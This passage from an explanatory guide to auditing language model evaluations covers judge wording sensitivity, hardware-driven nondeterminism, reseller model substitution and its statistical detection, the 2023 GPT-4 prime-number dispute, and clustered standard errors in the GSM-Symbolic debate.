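Even if a judge corrects for the effects of wording on the tested model, the wording of its own instructions may still affect the verdict. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. They gave each judge two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and ran each instruction twice. A judge can give different verdicts even when the instruction is identical, so they counted only the extra disagreement caused by the rewording.

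Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, 5.7 when they decided whether statements were true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for the similarity of judges from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish a loss above two points, their threshold for practical importance, only for the coherence and truth tasks. The coherence loss fell to 7.4 points when they reduced the ratings to high and low, so most of it came from the five-point scale.

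*JudgeSense* presents this as a reply to Hua and colleagues, who compared ways of scoring a model without measuring how much the scorer depends on its instructions. The point is fair, but Hua's judges had an easier task because they were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. The judges in *JudgeSense* had to decide for themselves what was true or coherent. The losses are probably smaller when a judge has an answer key.

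Grading can be unreliable even with an answer key. Jo and colleagues had five models grade the same Qwen3-32B answers to trivia questions against a key. Three of them gave scores between 47.6 and 49.5 per cent, one gave 3.1 per cent and another gave 93.9 per cent. A human check showed that the lowest-scoring grader tended to mark answers incorrect, and the highest-scoring one tended to mark them correct, regardless of the answer.

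Running the judge at a low temperature, which reduces the randomness in its choice of tokens, makes its verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on the prompt's wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* that at temperature zero, one judge almost always gave the same verdict on identical prompts, but their measure of how much wording affected its verdicts rose nearly fivefold.

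Synthetic tasks with short answers can avoid most of this. The answer to a box question is one of eight words, so a program can mark it consistently. The auditor can also count unreadable replies separately from wrong ones. If a model gives 160 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 replies from which the program can't read a colour, it scores 76 per cent of all 210 instances and 89 per cent of the readable ones. The first figure also depends on the model's ability to follow the format, which matters if other software has to use its output. For the 30 unreadable replies, a person or a second model can pick out the colour without seeing the key, and the program can then mark it.

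### What to fix and what to report

Elicitation means the choices that affect how much of its ability a model shows. An auditor should make these choices before the main run and keep them the same for every model where possible. The auditor should also publish them with the score, the exact prompt, the temperature and the scoring code.

- The system prompt is text that an operator places before the user's message, often with instructions about tone and format. An endpoint may have none, while a chat product usually has a long one. This is one possible reason for the finding in the title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*.
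- Worked examples show a base model what the task is. Qian and colleagues found that five examples gave a more informative evaluation than none in 70 per cent of comparisons. But examples can also bias the answer. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama2-70b-Chat a sample layout ending in "Answer: C", its first-token choice was C about 85 per cent of the time, so the answers in the examples should vary.
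- The reasoning budget is how much a model may write to itself before answering. With reasoning on, the MMLU scores of the five models that Jo and colleagues tested rose by between 3.7 and 11.8 points. They read probabilities in one mode and text in the other, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain.
- The output limit cuts off a reply after a set number of tokens. At a limit of 4,096, between 2.8 and 6.8 per cent of those models' MMLU replies ended before the reasoning did. Auditors should report how many replies hit the limit, which also became an issue in a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.
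- Tools can change what a task measures. A model that can run code can solve the box task with a short loop, which tests programming more than following references in text.
- The number of attempts matters most when one success is enough. A model that guesses among seven boxes is right 14 per cent of the time on one attempt, but at least once in five independent attempts 54 per cent of the time.

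Wording needs a different treatment because no single prompt is correct. *State of What Art?* recommends choosing how to summarize scores across prompts according to the purpose of the evaluation. The average score over many prompts indicates how well a model handles the different ways people may phrase a request, so it suits an audit of a general-purpose assistant. It should be reported with the range, as a re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic could do after trying five prompt formats. The score on the best prompt suits a company that will build one fixed prompt into its product. It also suits an auditor who wants to know whether a model can do something at all, such as something dangerous, since a user with bad intentions will keep trying until a prompt works.

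A model's score with its best prompt can be far above its average across prompts. On a rhyming task in the same study, Falcon-Instruct-7b scored 74 per cent with its best prompt and 17 per cent on average.

The best score is also partly luck. If 12 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50 per cent and the auditor tries each on its own 100 instances, the highest score will be about 58 per cent on average. The auditor should therefore choose the prompt on one set of instances and report its score on another, which a generator can easily supply. Running every prompt on every instance can be expensive, but *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) describes how to estimate the spread of scores over 100 or more prompts from a limited number of evaluations.

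## Can someone else repeat the audit and get the same result?

Suppose an auditor asks a model 210 box questions and reports a score of 76 per cent, and a second auditor tries to confirm it. They first have to agree on what counts as the same result. The strictest standard is that every reply matches word for word. A looser one is that individual replies may differ, but the total score stays within the range that chance would explain. A third is that the same conclusion holds on new questions drawn from the generator, for example that the model follows chains of up to four notes and fails on longer ones.

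Reproducing identical text helps people check that a published log is genuine and track down bugs. It is of little use to the delivery firm that wants to trace parcels, which needs the conclusion to hold for new instances because its own records will always be new. An audit can easily fail the strict standard while meeting the other two, even when nobody has changed the model.

### One model, different answers

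Because of rounding, a model's reply to the same prompt can change with the hardware, even under greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the model's most probable next token. Many auditors use this method and expect identical replies because it makes no random choices.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. BF16, a 16-bit format in which providers commonly run language models, can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078) between 1 and 2, and rounds everything else in that range. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 again rounds down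 to 1. The 32-bit format, FP32, has much finer steps, and both orders give the same answer in this example.

A language model performs a huge number of such additions for each token, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides them among many parallel threads. The order of the additions depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, which is how many requests the server processes together. On a commercial endpoint, the batch includes other customers' requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these requests can therefore slightly alter the probabilities behind an auditor's reply.

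Small differences in token probabilities between runs usually don't change the output, because one token is well ahead of the rest, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan's examples, two runs had produced identical text up to a point. One run then gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while the other gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, therefore wrote "know" in one run and "have" in the other. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single change can alter the rest of the text. Reasoning models are especially likely to diverge in this way, because they write thousands of tokens before answering and many of their choices are close.

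Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects scores by running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They kept the prompts the same and used greedy decoding throughout. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings, equivalent to nearly three problems. In FP32 the standard deviation was zero.

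This was the most extreme result in BF16. The next largest, for another reasoning model on the same 30 problems, was 4.60 points, and a model of similar size that does not reason at length varied by only 1.71. The size of the test also matters a lot. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the first model's accuracy varied by about one point in BF16, even though the runs failed the same-text standard on nearly every problem, producing different text in at least one setting.

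Yuan and colleagues recommend one of two procedures. An auditor can sample with some randomness, repeat the test many times, and report the average accuracy, the average length and error bars. On AIME'24 in BF16, one model's average accuracy varied between hardware settings by 1.7 points with 16 repeats and by 0.4 points with 64. Alternatively, the auditor can do a single greedy run in FP32, which roughly doubles the memory and time required. A compromise called LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, using 34 per cent less memory than full FP32. The exact figures may not apply to the largest current models, which Yuan and colleagues did not test.

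Changing the number format can change a model's output even on the same GPU. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) kept the GPU fixed and compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format that has finer steps but a smaller range. Repeated runs within one format were identical to the last bit, but switching formats changed the text for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the task. With the small model TinyLlama, the text changed for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts first differed.

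As with rewording, a stable total can hide changes in individual answers. Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 100 school mathematics problems in each format. It solved 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but nine of the problems were solved only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19 answers had changed. A second model, which was 66 per cent accurate, changed on only 2 per cent of the problems. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they are a reason for caution about findings that rest on single answers, such as "the model fails when the starting box is blue".

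An auditor who has the weights can promise that anyone using the same software, number format, GPUs and batch size will get the same text. In FP32, the text will nearly always match on other machines too. The score and the conclusion should hold on any reasonable hardware if the probe set is large enough. An auditor who uses an endpoint doesn't control the hardware or the batch and usually can't see the number format, so they can't safely promise identical text. The score and the conclusion can still be repeatable, but only while the provider keeps serving the same model.

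### Which model answered?

Even when a model's weights are published, endpoints that offer it under the same name can behave differently. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied the market through AI Ping, a service run by their own company. It listed 29 providers in the last quarter of 2025, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. For the same model, speed, maximum prompt length and error handling varied more than listed prices did. Some endpoints returned incorrect status codes or empty error messages. An auditor's program could easily count such an error as a wrong answer, and a short length limit could make a model seem unable to handle long documents. Li and colleagues did not test whether the answers were equally good across providers.

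The providers' settings can also affect the answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) examined 37 endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Some used 16-bit weights, some 8-bit, and eight used 4-bit weights, which save memory but round much more coarsely. Ten stated no precision. Six ignored the requested temperature, so an auditor who requested greedy decoding from them might not have got it. The Qwen developer's own endpoint applied a penalty that discourages the model from reusing words. That could matter in the box task, where a correct reply must repeat colour names.

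None of this is necessarily dishonest, but resellers are a more serious problem. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated unofficial services that claim to provide closed models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell access. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. They then tested eight models on each of three services, 24 endpoints in all, using a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar replies.

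Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. The "GPT-5" offered by two services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Two services appeared to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the program on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases, far too few to account for eleven mismatches. However, that trial covered only three models. Four of the eleven mismatches also don't look like fraud, because the best match was a larger or newer model from the same company, which a reseller would have little reason to substitute. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for a model's identity, not proof.

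It can be hard to tell from a test score that a reseller has substituted a different model. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B. The real models score 44.6 and 42.9 per cent respectively on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so an auditor using only that test would probably see nothing wrong. The gap is wider on competition mathematics, where they score 14.4 and 3.3 per cent.

Conversely, all three services' "Gemini 2.5 Flash" endpoints matched the right model, two of them closely, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent from Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. An auditor testing Gemini 2.5 Flash through any of these services would have badly underestimated its medical knowledge, even after an identity check.

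### Comparing an endpoint with a reference copy

When a model's weights are public, the auditor can run a copy and compare its replies with the endpoint's. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one reply per prompt from the endpoint and many from the copy. They score every reply by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens ranks, then find the endpoint reply's percentile among the copy's replies. If the two models are the same, the endpoint's reply is another draw from the same source, so over many prompts the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch together, the endpoint differs from the copy in some way.

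Zhu and colleagues use ordinary-looking prompts because a dishonest provider that recognised a test could send it to the genuine model. A provider can also cheat on only some requests, for example by sending one in ten to a cheaper model to save money, while the other nine still get genuine replies.

This test relies on the auditor knowing the endpoint's settings, which even honest providers often don't publish. A higher temperature or a hidden system prompt shifts the percentiles just as a different model would. Mei and colleagues therefore designed API-TAIL, a four-step test of whether the replies could have come from the claimed model under any of a range of legitimate settings.

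1. The auditor sends, say, 200 different prompts and collects one reply to each. The local copy reads each reply and calculates the surprisal of every token, −log q, where q is the probability the copy gave that token. Improbable tokens have a high surprisal. The copy's probabilities also determine what surprisal to expect at that point, H, and its variance, σ². Over the whole reply, the score is

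> z = Σ(surprisal − H) / √(Σσ²)

A reply from the claimed model should score near 0, and a score of 3 means the reply is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

2. The program recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. A provider's settings tend to make all its replies more or less surprising together, and this step cancels much of that common shift. A handful of replies from another model will still stand out.

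3. The program counts the replies with a score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, 200 genuine replies would include only 0.27 of these on average.

4. The count has to exceed a threshold before the test flags the endpoint. To set it, the auditor has the local copy write replies under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, precisions, penalties and system prompts, and simulates 2,000 honest audits of each. For each configuration the program finds the count that only about 5 per cent of honest audits exceed, and the largest of these becomes the threshold. In the experiments it was between five and eight replies out of 200.

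Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest and free of unusual settings. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate (the share of its audits that flagged it) above 0.069. They then mixed replies from other models into genuine ones. With 200 requests and 10 per cent substitution, the test's power (its chance of flagging the endpoint) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model, claimed model and reply length. The median was 0.99. An audit cost less than 16 cents in charges and took between two and eight minutes on one GPU.

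In the remaining three settings, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, and the power was 0.33, 0.42 and 0.00. With 400 requests, the power rose to 0.62 and 0.71 in the first two settings and stayed at zero in the third. The method is most likely to fail in this case because 20 substituted replies must include several that are very improbable under the newer model, and a closely related model writes few of those. Old and new versions of a model are also what an auditor most needs to tell apart when a provider is slow to update its servers.

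A flag doesn't prove substitution either. One endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones. Five Gemma endpoints with 4-bit weights or a fixed temperature failed between 13 and 53 per cent of audits with long replies. These flags are still useful to an auditor, because such settings may also change the score.

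If a check for model substitution finds none, the auditor can be fairly confident in the overall score. Sending 10 per cent of the box questions to a model that is 30 points less accurate lowers the expected score by only three points, and heavier substitution is easier to detect. The auditor can be much less confident in a claim about rare behaviour, since one reply in ten could come from a model the auditor never meant to test.

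### When there is no reference copy

Nobody outside the company has a copy of a closed model to compare replies against. An auditor who buys access through a reseller can instead compare its replies with those from the developer's own endpoint, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their statistical test of whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution missed 19 per cent of the substitutions in a controlled trial. If the developer's endpoint is itself in doubt, no independent reference exists. In principle, a provider could supply a cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given reply, but Chauvin and colleagues note that such proofs take several minutes to generate even for a model with 13 billion parameters. Methods that need less computation exist, but they also require the provider's cooperation.

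An auditor can still compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. In the method Chauvin and colleagues propose, the auditor sends the single letter "x" as a prompt, requests one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These vary between requests because of the rounding described above, so the auditor averages each token's log-probability over many requests in each of two periods and measures how far apart the averages are. To judge whether the gap is more than noise, the auditor shuffles the requests between the periods many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one.

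Checking the probabilities for a single output token could detect one step of further training in models that Chauvin and colleagues had altered themselves. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating 100 multiple-choice questions and $146 for comparing longer replies. One token is enough because most changes to a model affect all its weights, and so the probabilities after almost any prompt.

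Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, where customers may expect more stability. About four in five of the endpoints served open-weight models, so a high proportion was to be expected. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of these added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes therefore remain unconfirmed, although the threshold was strict, requiring the gap to exceed its recent average by 12 standard deviations.

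The method has three weaknesses for an auditor. It needs log-probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. A change in them could come from a new model, a new system prompt or a new type of GPU, and the test can't show which. It also detects only changes that happen after tracking begins, so it can show that an endpoint stayed the same throughout an audit but not that the endpoint was serving the advertised model to begin with.

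For a closed model, the auditor should start tracking changes to the model before the first question and stop after the last. If the endpoint returns no log-probabilities, the auditor can ask it the same block of questions at the beginning and the end and compare the scores. This would catch a large change but could easily miss a small one. The auditor has to rely on the provider's word for the model's identity, and the report should say so.

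### The prime numbers of 2023

An early attempt to measure change in a closed model went wrong for a different reason. In July 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, all available through OpenAI's endpoint. In one test, they asked the models 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?" and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. The average length of GPT-4's replies fell from 821 characters to fewer than four, because it had stopped showing any reasoning and just answered "No".

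All 500 of the original numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and ran the same models on 500 composite numbers. They multiplied pairs of primes to get numbers in the same range as the originals, and excluded any with a prime factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. A model that always answers "prime" gets a perfect score on primes but does no better than guessing on an equal mix of primes and composites.

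GPT-4's behavior had changed, but the test recorded this as a collapse in ability. The long replies from March did not show much ability either. In an example that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, the model listed the primes it would have to divide by but did none of the divisions. It then stated that none divided the number and concluded that the number was prime. They argue that in most cases none of the four versions carried out the check.

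A similar problem affected the coding test. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that this was because the June version put formatting marks around its code, but they did not remove the marks and test the code itself. Such a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but it is a different finding and has a different remedy. The study also doesn't show that OpenAI changed a model in secret, since the two versions were openly dated.

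This result would have been repeatable. Anyone who put the same 500 questions to the same two versions would have seen the same collapse, and so would anyone who drew 500 new primes, because new questions from the same generator have the same fault. Narayanan and Kapoor found the fault by changing the design to test numbers that were not prime, for which the right answer was "no". A generator that balanced "yes" and "no" answers would have prevented the fault.

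### What the auditor should publish

Narayanan and Kapoor could diagnose the problem because Chen and colleagues had published their questions and the models' replies. An audit of the box task could publish a record like this one, with invented details:

```
Generator     boxes 1.4; 20 boxes, k = 1 to 7, 30 instances per k
Seeds         5001 to 5210
Prompts       prompts.jsonl: full text as sent; no system prompt added
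Model         name requested, and name returned with each reply
Dates         3 to 5 November 2026; time stamp on each request
Provider      developer's own endpoint, no reseller
Precision     not stated by provider
Decoding      temperature 0, top-p 1, limit 4,096 tokens, reasoning on
Attempts      5 per instance; failed requests logged separately
Raw outputs   replies.jsonl: complete and unedited
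Grader        grade.py 1.2; unreadable replies counted separately
```

The record should include the exact prompts as well as the seeds, because a later version of the generator may produce different text from the same seed. If the auditor ran the model locally, the precision line should also give the type and number of GPUs, the batch size and the software versions, because nobody can expect to reproduce the model's output without them. Where the provider doesn't disclose something, the auditor should write "not stated" rather than leave the line blank. If the precision is marked this way, for example, readers will know that the number format could explain a different score in a later audit.

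Researchers can easily leave out the provider's name because they tend to think of themselves as testing a model, not a service. Zhang and colleagues ask authors to disclose which endpoint they used and to verify it where they can. Dates matter too, because in 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months, so a model name without a date could soon refer to a different version.

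An auditor who wants to reuse a probe set can limit contamination by withholding it for a while and publishing the generator with different seeds. Until the auditor publishes the original set, outsiders can check the conclusion but not the score.

Besides the prompts, the raw outputs are the most important thing for an auditor to save. With them, anyone without access to the model can still correct a faulty grader, count the unreadable replies or notice that the model always gives the same answer. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper. Researchers who had used one of those four and kept only the scores can no longer find out which model they tested.

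## How many instances and templates does a claim need?

A score on a probe set is an estimate, because another draw from the same generator would have given a slightly different one. The standard error (SE) measures how much such estimates typically vary. If a model gets a share p of n independent instances right,

> SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is the 95 per cent interval, which would contain the true score in about 95 of 100 such audits. The model that solved 183 of 200 marble problems scored 91.5 per cent. Its standard error is 2.0 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 87.6 to 95.4 per cent. Halving the width takes four times as many instances. The formula gives zero for a model that makes no mistakes, so a clean record needs a different calculation.

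*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and the confidence interval applies only to that population. All 200 marble problems came from one template, so their interval applies only to problems with the same wording but different names and numbers. An auditor who wants to generalise to other wordings needs more templates.

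### Instances from one template are not independent

If a model misreads a phrase in a template, it will probably get most of that template's instances wrong, so an auditor who has seen ten of them will learn little from the fiftieth. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar scores are within a template. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between templates. At ρ = 0, knowing the template doesn't help to predict whether the model will succeed. At ρ = 1, the model gets all of a template's instances right or all of them wrong.

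With m instances per template, the variance of the average score is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor called the design effect:

> design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in groups. Dividing the number of instances by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent instances that would give the same precision.

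Suppose an auditor writes 100 templates, generates 50 instances from each, and finds that a model gets 80 per cent of the 5,000 right. The simple formula gives an interval of ±1.1 points. If ρ is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 5,000 instances carry the information of about 318, and the interval widens to ±4.4 points. Other ways of dividing up the work give quite different results at the same accuracy and the same ρ:

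| Templates | Instances per template | Total instances | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | ±4.8 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 318 | ±4.4 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 333 | ±4.3 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,351 | ±2.1 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | ±1.1 points |

The effective sample size can't exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, however many instances the auditor generates. The 200 marble problems share one template, so at ρ = 0.3 the limit is 3.3, and they provide about as much evidence about other wordings as three independent problems would.

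Adding templates therefore usually helps more than adding instances, unless ρ is close to zero or templates are too expensive to write and check in large numbers. For a fixed budget, the best number of instances per template is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), where c is the cost of a template divided by the cost of running one instance. If a template costs as much as 100 instances and ρ is 0.3, the best number is about 15 instances per template.

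In practice, ρ can be far above 0.3. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) contains industrial maintenance questions that a program generated from symbolic rules, about 45 per rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.896, so the design effect was about 40, and 45 questions on one rule gave little more information than a single question. For a model with 75 per cent accuracy, accounting for this widened the interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

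An auditor who already has the results can use clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, instead of calculating ρ. These add a term for every pair of instances from the same group. The term is positive when the model does better than its average on both or worse on both. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it rose by only about 10%. The method works poorly with only a few groups, because they provide too little evidence of how much groups differ.

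Repeated attempts at one instance form a group too. If the auditor runs 210 box questions five times each, the sample is still 210 questions, not 1,050. Averaging the attempts does remove some of the randomness in the model's replies. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from zero to 100 per cent. Two attempts per question then reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but more attempts can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this randomness, because doing so may increase the differences between questions. For example, a question that the model would get right 60 per cent of the time may become one that it always gets right.

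### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

The best-known dispute over these issues concerns school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that models scored well on GSM8K partly because its questions had leaked into their training data. They picked 100 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions at random, turned each into a template, and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. The resulting 5,000 questions formed 50 sets of 100, each with one variant of every original. They tested 25 models, showing each one eight worked examples and using greedy decoding where the endpoint allowed it.

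Scores varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did worse on the variants than on the originals. Gemma2-9B, for instance, scored 87 per cent on the originals and averaged 79.1 per cent on the variants. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then made the problems harder by adding clauses. The instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B's score fell to 68.1 per cent with one extra clause in each question and to 41.8 per cent with two, while the score of the strongest model, o1-preview, barely changed. They also tested clauses that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's score dropped from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent, and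 Phi-3-mini's was more than 65 points lower than on the original questions.

They concluded from these results that the models' reasoning was fragile and probably closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to logic, and proposed that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

### How much variation is surprising?

In the first detailed reply, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) pointed out that some variation between sets is inevitable. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of four points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. Chance also explains the larger spread on harder questions, because the variance of the score is proportional to p(1 − p), which grows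 as the accuracy p falls towards 50 per cent.

The observed spread was smaller than this, as it should be when every set contains the same 100 templates. The differences between templates then cancel out, and the variance between sets is only (1 − ρ) times the simple formula's value, so published figures are enough to work out ρ. Gemma2-9B's standard deviation across the sets was 2.99 points, compared with 4.07 from the formula, which implies a ρ of about 0.46. The same calculation for the 20 models in a later reproduction gives values from about 0.2 to 0.7, with a median near 0.5. At a ρ of 0.5, the 5,000 variants provide about as much information as 200 independent questions.

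Ivanova and colleagues also argued that variation need not come from poor reasoning, since people and models both make arithmetic slips. Mirzadeh and colleagues answered in a later version of their paper that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses. They therefore expected the instances of a template to be all right or all wrong, and took any variation as evidence against understanding. They granted that people make slips too, but thought these very rare in sums this simple. The variation shows that the models weren't following a flawless procedure, but it could come either from matching patterns or from setting up the right sum and sometimes adding it up wrongly.

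### Did the scores really fall?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the drop by comparing the 50 variant scores with the original score in a one-sample t-test, and found significant differences for nearly all the models they plotted. That test treats the original score as exact, but the score came from a single set of 100 questions and is as uncertain as the score on any one set of variants. Ivanova and colleagues instead used a test that allows for uncertainty in both the original and variant scores. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues dispute the assumptions behind this test but agree that their results are not significant under them.

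Two of those four differences are doubtful for another reason. *GSM-Symbolic* reports the same variant score, 25.6 per cent, and the same standard deviation for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50 and 33 per cent on the originals. It also reports 74.6 per cent for both Llama3-8b and its tuned version. This looks like a copying error, which would explain Gemma-7b's apparent loss of 24 points and Llama3-8b's apparent gain of nearly 14. Neither change appeared when other researchers reran the models.

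Those researchers were Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They tested 20 of the open-weight models, which gave them the individual answers that Ivanova and colleagues had lacked. They could then fit a mixed model, a regression that estimates the effect of interest while allowing each template its own difficulty:

> log odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + u(template)

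Here *variant* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and b measures the drop. The term u(template) is a random effect that is high for easy templates and low for hard ones, and the regression treats its values as random draws from a wider population of templates. The regression therefore compares each original with its own variants, which usually makes a real difference easier to detect.

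To find out how much b depended on the particular templates, Długosz and colleagues refitted the regression 2,000 times for each language model, each time using 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. Resampling single questions instead would have treated the variants as independent and made the results look too precise.

Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop, meaning that a difference so large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if variants and originals were equally hard. But 20 tests at that level will produce one false positive on average even if the variants are no harder than the originals. Długosz and colleagues therefore also applied the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. The drop for phi-2,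 from 60.0 to 39.7 per cent, had a p-value below 0.001 and remained significant. The next smallest p-value was 0.013, above the threshold of 0.05/19 = 0.0026, so no other model's drop remained significant.

### Larger numbers and other prompts

The variants could also be harder than the originals because they used larger numbers. In the example template in *GSM-Symbolic*, the original question involves 62 toys, while the variants involve between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that this change alone would reduce Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all three sums correctly from 86.6 to 82.1 per cent.

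Długosz and colleagues checked the whole set with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.12, so the share of numbers below some cut-off was 12 percentage points lower in the variants. When they added a measure of each question's number size to the regression, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

But an effect can lose statistical significance without disappearing. For gemma-2b, the odds of a correct answer on a variant were 0.42 times the odds on an original before the adjustment and 0.49 times after it. The estimate hardly changed, but it had been close to the significance threshold. For Phi-3.5-mini the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, which better supports attributing the drop in accuracy to the larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also checked arithmetic and found that the tuned Gemma2-9B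 got 98.3 per cent of its calculations right on the variants, compared with 98.9 per cent on GSM8K. That fits the re-evaluation, where larger numbers made no detectable difference to the base version of the same model.

Długosz and colleagues then tried four other prompts on the eight models, changing how the worked examples were written. One used plainer wording. Another set out each solution under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The remaining two, one simple and one with the same structure, asked for a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the four prompts. The pattern of results suggested different weaknesses in different models:

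- phi-2 still lost 8 and 17 points with the two written prompts, but had no significant drop when it wrote code. This points to trouble with arithmetic.
- gemma-2b lost 10 points with the plain wording and none with the headings, perhaps because the headings helped it keep track of which number belonged to what.
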